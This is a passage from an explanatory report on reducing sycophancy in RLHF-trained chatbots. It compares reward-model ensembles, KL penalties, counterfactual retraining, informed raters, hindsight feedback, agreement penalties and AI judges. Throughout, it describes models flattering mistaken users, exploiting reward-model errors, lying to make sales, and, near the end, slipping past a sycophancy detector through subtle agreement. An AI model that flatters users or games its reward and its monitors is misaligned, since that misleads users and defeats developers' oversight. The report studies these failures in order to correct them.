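Where the reward model does mispredict people's judgments, developers need new comparisons rather than more training on old ones. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whether their accuracy comes from model size or from more data.

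Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, asking people about the responses the chatbot has recently begun to give and then fitting a new reward model. This addresses extremal error directly, because the unusual responses become part of the training data. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to k rounds:

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a single reward model loses the whole gain by d = 7.4. With four rounds, the gain at that distance would be 5.1. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Rounds would not help if raters like flattery, because raters would see more flattering responses each time and each new reward model would learn how much they liked those responses.

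A larger reward model may be better at checking the user's claim, but size isn't the only factor. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. AllenAI's model rewarded agreement with mistaken users almost twice as often as Skywork's, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. The Skywork model also led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models' general accuracy, but it still often rewarded agreement with mistaken users, so choosing the most accurate reward model would not have eliminated the problem.

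### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them or taking the lowest. If only one model overrates a response, this reduces or removes the error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles often limit the damage from strong optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles kept the errors that all members shared, such as the unexplained preference for lists.

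Afrin and Shihab show how little averaging achieves when errors are similar. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.19 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.25.

Ensembles also limit how much best-of-N can exploit the remaining error. With normally distributed errors, the chosen response's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v·log N) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, excluding any error common to all responses to a prompt, which cannot affect the choice. A single model with an error variance of 1 has the same limit at N = 16 as the five correlated models have at N = 27. If the five models' errors were uncorrelated, they would reach that limit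 at an N of about a million.

Later results outside sycophancy are consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics with other language models' judgments as the reward. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, apparently because the model had found wrong answers that all the evaluators accepted.

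Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. Suppose people prefer the correction to the agreeing answer. All five models score the correction at 0, while four score the agreeing answer at +1 and one scores it at −1. The agreeing answer ranks above the correction if its scores are averaged (+0.6), but below it if the lowest score is used (−1). If all five models make the same mistake, taking the lowest score doesn't fix it.

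If approval itself is flawed, an ensemble that predicts it perfectly will not reduce sycophancy. When raters favor agreement 60–40 and every member predicts this correctly, both the average and the lowest score favor agreement by 0.4. The lowest score could still reduce sycophancy if one member wrongly predicted that raters preferred correction, but only because of that member's error.

### KL penalties and early stopping

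Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and optimize less against it, either by raising the KL penalty or by ending training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods had much the same effect. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Less optimization works well against extremal error. In the earlier example where people like praise up to a point but the reward model keeps rewarding more of it, the chatbot reaches the best level of praise at β = 8, and a developer can stop there. Less optimization can also help when the reward model wrongly favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others. In the earlier example of this, agreement falls slightly at β = 1 but doubles at β = 5.

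When raters favor agreement, any amount of optimization increases it. The formula from Shapira and colleagues for weak optimization implies that a stronger KL penalty makes this increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. With a 60–40 majority for agreement, lowering the optimization strength β from 5 to 1 leaves the chatbot at 27% agreement instead of 65%, which is still higher than the 20% it started with.

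A lower β also means the chatbot improves less in other respects. Suppose the same raters prefer clear answers to muddled ones 80% of the time, and the starting model is clear 20% of the time, whether or not it agrees with the user. At β = 5 it becomes clear 99.6% of the time, but at β = 1 only 50%. A developer who uses human ratings to decide when to stop would have no reason to accept this loss, because with an accurate reward model, ratings never fall as β rises.

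### Making the score ignore a feature

Several recent methods try to stop reward models from rewarding features that merely accompany good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. One part has to predict which response people prefer, and the score depends on that part alone. Training discourages the other part from carrying any information about preferences, so that it can absorb irrelevant features such as length.

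To test CausalRM, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

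*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports a similar weakness in ordinary reward models. When the amount of injected sycophancy differed between training and test data, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, no better than random scores. These experiments show that a planted cue can badly distort a reward model's scores, and that CausalRM can largely prevent this. They provide little evidence about flattery that raters like, because the phrase in the CausalRM test does not even agree with anything the user has said. If raters chose answers for their flattery, flattery would help predict their choices, so CausalRM's training would favor keeping it in the score.

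Other methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature. Wang and colleagues' method, which sharply reduced use of a planted phrase of agreement, trains the reward model to give similar distributions of scores to responses with and without the feature. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model to predict human choices while limiting how much information its internal activity carries about the feature. The method measures this with mutual information, so it can also remove nonlinear relationships.

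Such methods can reduce sycophancy even when raters reward it, but then they no longer make the reward model more accurate. Wang and colleagues accept this in principle. In their causal diagram, the unwanted feature can influence people's labels directly, and they aim to estimate a "true reward" behind those labels.

The drop in accuracy may be hard to notice. If agreement wins 60% of comparisons and nothing else distinguishes the responses, a reward model that ignores agreement has an average loss of 0.693 instead of 0.673. Yet at β = 5, the chatbot continues to agree 20% of the time instead of rising to 65%.

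A developer could also raise the scores of replies that correct the user without changing the reward for agreement. If these replies lose partly because they are long and cautious, removing the penalties for length and hedging should help. Fein and colleagues reduced both penalties with the deletion method that had failed for agreement. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% without the hedging direction and fell to 69.3% without the length direction. When they used the reward model without the length direction to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not test either change on replies to users who were wrong.

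Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty made responses shorter, but it also made them more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Similarly, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for saying "you are right" might start to praise the question or avoid mentioning the user's error.

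Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a repair to a reward model removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because optimization changes which responses the language model gives. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimizing at least two language models against the repaired reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their responses as well as correctness.

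### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues more directly showed reward models examples in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. They started from Skywork comparisons in which neither response had the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add it, for instance by making the response more agreeable, and the other response remained the preferred one. They used 500 such pairs for sycophancy and 750 or 1,000 for each of the other features. For lists and jargon, they also added ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

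After retraining, the four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 32.5% of test pairs on average, down from 39.4%. Their general accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed. But the change in disagreement varied widely between features, and for sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

The table shows how retraining changed the reward models' choices. The last two columns assume that every changed choice went from the version with the feature to the version without it. If c choices in 100 change and disagreement with the human majority rises by m points, then (c − m)/2 of those choices moved toward the majority and (c + m)/2 moved away.

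| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | Choices that moved toward people, per 100 pairs | Choices that moved away, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | 26 | 4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | 21 | 4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | 9 | 6 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | 2 | 6 |

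Retraining lowered the reward for every feature, but this brought the reward models closer to people only on features the models had overrated. Before retraining, the models had chosen lists as often as people did and agreeable answers slightly less often, so Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the results for lists and sycophancy as overcorrection. When the researchers later retrained the models on several features at once, they included only length, jargon and vagueness.

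Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, but there is too little data on sycophancy to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in disagreement runs from −11.0 to +18.7 points, and the fall in how often the reward models chose agreement could also be due to chance. The raters' votes on these pairs were close to what random voting would produce. The gains for vagueness and jargon are much more certain. The experiment shows that the method can correct a large error in predicting what people prefer, but it gives no evidence that sycophancy involved such an error.

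The design of the pairs could also create a new error. GPT-4o added agreement only to responses that had already lost, so a reward model could learn to penalize agreement even when the user is right. This is the opposite of learning to reward all agreement because most users in the data are right. A safer set would include pairs where the user is right and the agreeing answer wins. The test prompts expressed opinions, so they could not show whether the retrained models had become worse at endorsing true claims. Lamparth and colleagues consider it essential to train a chatbot against the new reward model to tell whether a repair has worked, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do this.

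### When accuracy and less sycophancy conflict

Suppose a reward model scores agreement 0.4 higher than correction, and a developer uses counterfactual pairs to reverse that gap. At β = 5, a chatbot that starts at 20% agreement ends at 3% instead of 65%. If raters favor correction 60–40, the old reward gap had the wrong sign, so the change makes the reward model more accurate and the chatbot less sycophantic.

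If raters favor agreement 60–40, the chatbot improves just as much, but the reward model now gets the majority's preference wrong. Raters comparing the two chatbots' responses would prefer the less sycophantic one only 44% of the time. The developer has made both the reward model and the chatbot worse by the usual standards of agreement with human votes and approval from users.

The developer then has to decide whether the reward should predict what people choose or favor what serves them. Better modeling can show where that decision is necessary, but the developer still has to make it. For example, the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues included moral and interpersonal questions that users were wrong about. In those cases, a developer could reduce sycophancy by predicting the choices of Community Alignment's annotators more accurately, but would have to overrule the voters when using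 Chatbot Arena's data.

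## Remedies that change what is rewarded

If human raters reward sycophancy, developers can change how raters judge answers or overrule their judgments. Changing how raters judge should work best when they would choose differently if they knew more. Overruling them can work even when knowing more wouldn't change their choices, but developers then have to decide which answers deserve a lower reward.

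### Helping raters see the error

An obvious first step is to give raters time and a search engine, since the crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues did not look anything up. A rater who doesn't know whether the Great Wall is visible from space could then check. Developers can also hire raters who already know the subject.

A minority of informed raters can be enough to shift the majority of votes toward correction. Suppose ordinary raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and informed raters choose it 20% of the time. Most votes then favor correction once informed raters cast more than a quarter of them. If informed raters cast half, the agreeing answer gets 40% of the votes, and at β = 5 a chatbot that starts at 20% agreement ends at 3%, compared with 65% if all the raters are ordinary.

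Experts are scarce, though, and a chatbot may be more capable than they are. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. One approach is to give the rater a critique written by another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although they sometimes described problems that did not exist. These errors could lead a rater to reject a reply that correctly agreed with the user.

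In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers often compare it with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Ordinary preference training carries a similar risk, because nobody has to point out what is wrong with a persuasive answer.

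*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy to imitate RLHF. About half of its judges start with the correct belief and half with a mistaken one, so the researchers can count both the errors debate corrects and those it introduces. People corrected their judgments, but weaker AI models did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about AI judges, but it cites a comparison of four oversight methods, including debate, which all succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

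Judges still make many errors after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Whether 70% accuracy is good enough depends on how the errors are distributed across prompts, which the average does not show. If 70% of raters chose the correction on every prompt, training at β = 5 would reduce agreement from 20% to 0.4%, because optimization also amplifies a majority that is right. But if all the raters were right about the same 70% of claims and wrong about the other 30%, strong optimization would produce agreement on nearly all of the claims they got wrong, or about 30% overall.

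If the only fault is that the reward model ignores whether users are right, better-informed raters could make sycophancy worse, as in the earlier example.

### Changing who judges, and which prompts they see

Some raters know that an answer flatters the user and choose it anyway. Developers can instruct them to pick the answer that serves the user best, and check whether they do. Stiennon and colleagues used this approach to bring labelers' judgments of summaries close to the researchers' own. This may be harder when people judge advice about their own quarrels. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about sycophancy did not detectably change how understood people felt or how sure they were of being in the right.

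Someone other than the user could also judge the reply, an option that follows from Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about independent raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and sampling designed to capture diverse preferences.

A broader group may still leave the average in favor of agreement. If a developer pooled the Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment comparisons about invalid moral and interpersonal claims, with their margins of +23.4% and −2.3%, 91% would have to come from Community Alignment for the average to reach zero. With HH-RLHF in place of Chatbot Arena, the share would be 60%. (The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so changing the raters alone might have a different effect.)

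Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that quality control based on agreement between raters can miss a bias they share, because raters with the same bias also agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to disagreement and what the claim is about. This could help a reward model that ignores whether the user is right. In the earlier example, where users are right in 90% of comparisons and raters prefer the better answer 80–20, such a model gives agreement a reward advantage of 1.05, which is enough to raise a chatbot's rate of agreement from 20% to 98% at β = 5.

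If the data is balanced so that users are right in only half of the comparisons, agreement wins 50% of the votes and no longer has an advantage. Learning to tell true claims from false ones would then reduce the training loss by 0.19 instead of 0.07, so training would encourage it more strongly. Balancing corrects a misleading mix of prompts, but it does not change what raters like. If they favor agreement 60–40 even when the user is wrong, agreement still wins 70% of the balanced comparisons.

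### Waiting for the consequences

When people rate advice before they know how it turned out, developers can ask them to rate it again afterward. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides whether to buy something. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. Given this information, the evaluator compares two conversations, and training continues as usual.

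The simulation must not rely on what the chatbot said. If the simulator gives the television in the earlier example a 30% chance of being suitable, buying it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, however confidently the chatbot recommended it. A false claim that leads to a purchase therefore scores worse than an honest answer that does not lead to one.

Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the prediction, even if the simulator is inaccurate. The chatbot's statements cannot cause the simulator's mistakes, but training can still reinforce lies that benefit from them. For example, if the simulator wrongly gives the television a 60% chance of being suitable, the purchase scores 0.2, and a lie that leads to the purchase earns a reward.

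Researchers trained chatbots on simulated feedback, then had 200 people use one of two versions in a mock shop. Buyers learned whether the product met their needs, rated the service again and could return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
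| Real benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer looking only at those would have had no reason to choose the more useful chatbot. The later ratings also weaken the charge of paternalism, because the shoppers themselves preferred the honest service once they knew the outcome.

The shopping results are only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the chatbot exaggerated what a product could do rather than agreeing with a shopper's false belief. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0%, and the hindsight version 66.7%. These differences are small, but the training covered only shopping.

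Many conversations have no outcome that anybody can check soon. Advice about a restaurant may take years to prove wrong, and a simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Asking users to judge advice in hindsight also does little to protect third parties. Somebody who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never regret it, so a developer who cares about the friend would have to ask someone other than the user to judge the reply.

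If raters already prefer responses that correct the user but the reward model scores sycophantic ones higher, hindsight feedback does not directly fix the model's error. It could still reduce sycophancy by strengthening raters' preference for correction enough that the same error no longer reverses it.

### A penalty on agreement

Developers can also leave the votes as they are and subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement.

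Let m1 be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses and m0 the average over the correcting ones, which appeared earlier as m_agree and m_correct. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response changes this factor to

(m1/m0) × e^(−βλ)

The odds stay where they started when this factor is 1. Solving for λ gives

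λ* = max{0, (1/β) log(m1/m0)}

The maximum with zero means that there is no penalty on prompts where training would reduce agreement anyway.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement and an accurate reward model scores it 0.405 higher. Then m1 = 1.5^β and m0 = 1, so the penalty is ln 1.5 = 0.405 at every β. This cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the chatbot to its starting rate of 20%, not to zero. Lowering the rate to 5% at β = 5 would take a penalty of 0.717.

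When scores vary within each group, the right penalty also depends on β. In the earlier case where one correction in twenty is unusually tactful, the average reward gap is 0.85, but λ* is only 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 5. A developer who subtracted the average gap would penalize agreement too much in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more than the starting model, the penalized model is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting responses but keeps the relative probabilities within each group. In the earlier example where raters also prefer clear answers, the penalized chatbot therefore keeps the whole gain in clarity. Lowering β instead would lose much of that gain.

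The formula uses the learned reward, so the penalty works whether the bias came from people or from the reward model, but it is not equally good in both cases. The table shows how often a chatbot agrees after training at β = 5 if it agreed 20% of the time before.

| Remedy | Raters favor agreement 60–40, accurate reward model | Raters favor correction 60–40, reward model gets the sign wrong |
|---|---|---|
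| None | 65% | 65% |
| Reward model that predicts the votes accurately | 65% | 3% |
| Informed raters who favor correction 80–20, same reward-model error as before | about 0% | 1% |
| Agreement penalty of 0.405 | 20% | 20% |

If the only problem is an error in the reward model, the penalty leaves much more sycophancy than correcting the error would. A developer who saw the penalty stop agreement from rising might also fail to look for the error.

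Separate penalties for each prompt would take too much computation at scale and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also consider one penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong, chosen so that average agreement does not rise. Agreement can still rise on some prompts. Suppose the reward is 0.405 higher for agreement on half of the prompts and 0.405 higher for correction on the other half. At β = 5, a common penalty of about 0.22 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement is 39% on the first half and 1% on the second.

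Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training, and they consider it an open question how much better a minimal correction would work than cruder ones. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a cruder correction in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic responses. Then they replaced the reward R with R − λS, where S is the probe's score. They chose λ so that, across responses to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

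Papadatos and Freedman tested their penalty on comments about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less once the penalty was added. This showed that a reward model can contain usable information about sycophancy even when it scores sycophantic responses higher. They warn that probes can be brittle, and their method requires access to the reward model's internals.

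### Rewards with visible weights

Gaebler and colleagues make the penalty for sycophancy one of many weights in the reward. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored behaviors, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on 89 of these. When the weight fitted for one model favored sycophancy, the researchers could see the error and change the weight.

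Researchers increased the penalty for sycophancy when scoring responses, then fine-tuned three models on the highest-scoring of several existing responses to each prompt. They asked each model to rate the same text on a five-point scale twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because a sycophantic response could still score highest if the grader failed to detect the sycophancy.

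Their sycophancy score depends only on how the answer changes when the user's opinion is removed, so computing it does not require knowing whether the user is right. However, the score would not penalize a model for repeating a myth that it would also state without the user's opinion, and it might penalize a model for sensibly giving weight to a knowledgeable user.

A reward with visible weights could also help if the reward model predicts human approval inaccurately. It can only use the behaviors on its list, so it has fewer ways to learn an accidental pattern than an ordinary reward model. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by adding gender bias to the preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model, while the visible-weight rewards largely did not. But the researchers selected from fixed sets of responses, so the experiments do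 not show what would happen if the model could learn to produce new responses that exploit the grader.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian truth serum as the reward instead of human votes or correct answers. The psychologist Dražen Prelec devised this scoring rule for surveys. It favors answers that are more common than respondents predict.

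In this version, the respondents are replaced by 64 samples from one model, all answering the same true-or-false question while a user presses for one of the answers. Each sample contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The reward for the answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and a second term rewards accurate predictions.

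Suppose the user wrongly insists that the answer is "true", 30% of the responses give in, and every response predicts that 45% will. "True" then scores ln(0.30/0.45) = −0.41 and "false" scores ln(0.70/0.55) = +0.24, so training favors the correction. If the responses had predicted only 20%, "true" would score +0.41 and training would favor giving in. The method therefore depends on the model's predictions becoming accurate. Under idealized assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers score higher on average than sycophantic ones in a large enough group, but they do not prove that training reduces sycophancy.

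In the main test, the truth serum reduced how often a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer under pressure, from 23% of questions to 4%. The model's accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the changes further, to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is mainly of interest where correct answers are unavailable.

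The method worked less well on the four other models. On the same questions, three showed no significant reduction in sycophancy. The fourth began to give the same answer to every question, which counts as perfect resistance to pressure, so the researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand. All five models held their position longer on average in a separate test with repeated pressure, but the improvement was significant in only three.

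Since this reward involves no human preferences, it avoids both the raters' bias and any error in predicting their votes. It cannot correct a misconception that the model holds, because it rewards the model's own belief rather than the truth. It also doesn't measure whether an open-ended answer is clear or kind. Adding a preference-based reward for those qualities could bring back the original problem.

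### Deciding when the user is wrong

An agreement penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues propose applies only when the user is wrong, so a person or a program has to judge whether the user is wrong in every training prompt. If most users are right, even a good fact-checker will wrongly flag a large share of the prompts it flags. Suppose users are right 90% of the time and the checker is 95% accurate on both true and false claims. It will correctly flag 9.5% of all prompts and wrongly flag 4.5%, so in about a third of the flagged prompts, the penalty would discourage agreement with a user who was right.

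Contested questions may have no fact to check. A developer who penalizes a model for agreeing with a user about how to handle a quarrel is enforcing a view of good conduct. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with visible weights makes such choices easier to inspect but does not determine whose values should guide them.

### How training can get around a penalty

A model can agree without saying so, for example by leaving out the strongest objection to the user's claim. Shapira and colleagues warn that detectors have trouble distinguishing neutrality from soft endorsement, and that a model optimized against a detector can exploit its mistakes.

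Suppose a chatbot starts with 18% open agreement, 2% subtle agreement that the detector misses, and 80% correction. Both kinds of agreement earn 0.405 more reward than correction, and a penalty of 0.405 cancels this advantage for open agreement only. At β = 10, open agreement falls from 18% to 8%, while subtle agreement rises from 2% to 54%. The detector would show a decrease in agreement, although the true rate had risen from 20% to 62%.

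Optimization can also shift to a different fault, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. When they penalized length, the model's average stated confidence rose only from 80% to 84%, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage.

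The experiment did not penalize agreement, and the length penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy. But agreement and length are related. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that replies endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing either endorsement or length could therefore encourage the other.

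### Replacing the raters with a language model

Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which might avoid the biases of human raters. But AI judges can also be biased toward agreement, as the comparisons with human raters showed, and the written rules can add to that bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that emphasizing values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing their opposites. Some of the instructions in the experiment plainly favored agreement. The supportiveness instructions rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". Developers could catch wording this explicit by reading the instructions before training.

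Other cases would be harder to find by reading. When the researchers emphasized the opposite of empathy, the model still agreed inappropriately more often than it did with neutral instructions. The other 19 opposites reduced such agreement. Developers therefore also need to test what a judge rewards when the user is wrong.

The judges in this experiment scored responses directly during training, so there was no separate reward model that could predict their scores incorrectly. If reward-model error had been the only fault, direct scoring would remove it. But if human raters had favored correction, replacing them with a judge that favors agreement would introduce a bias that their votes did not contain.
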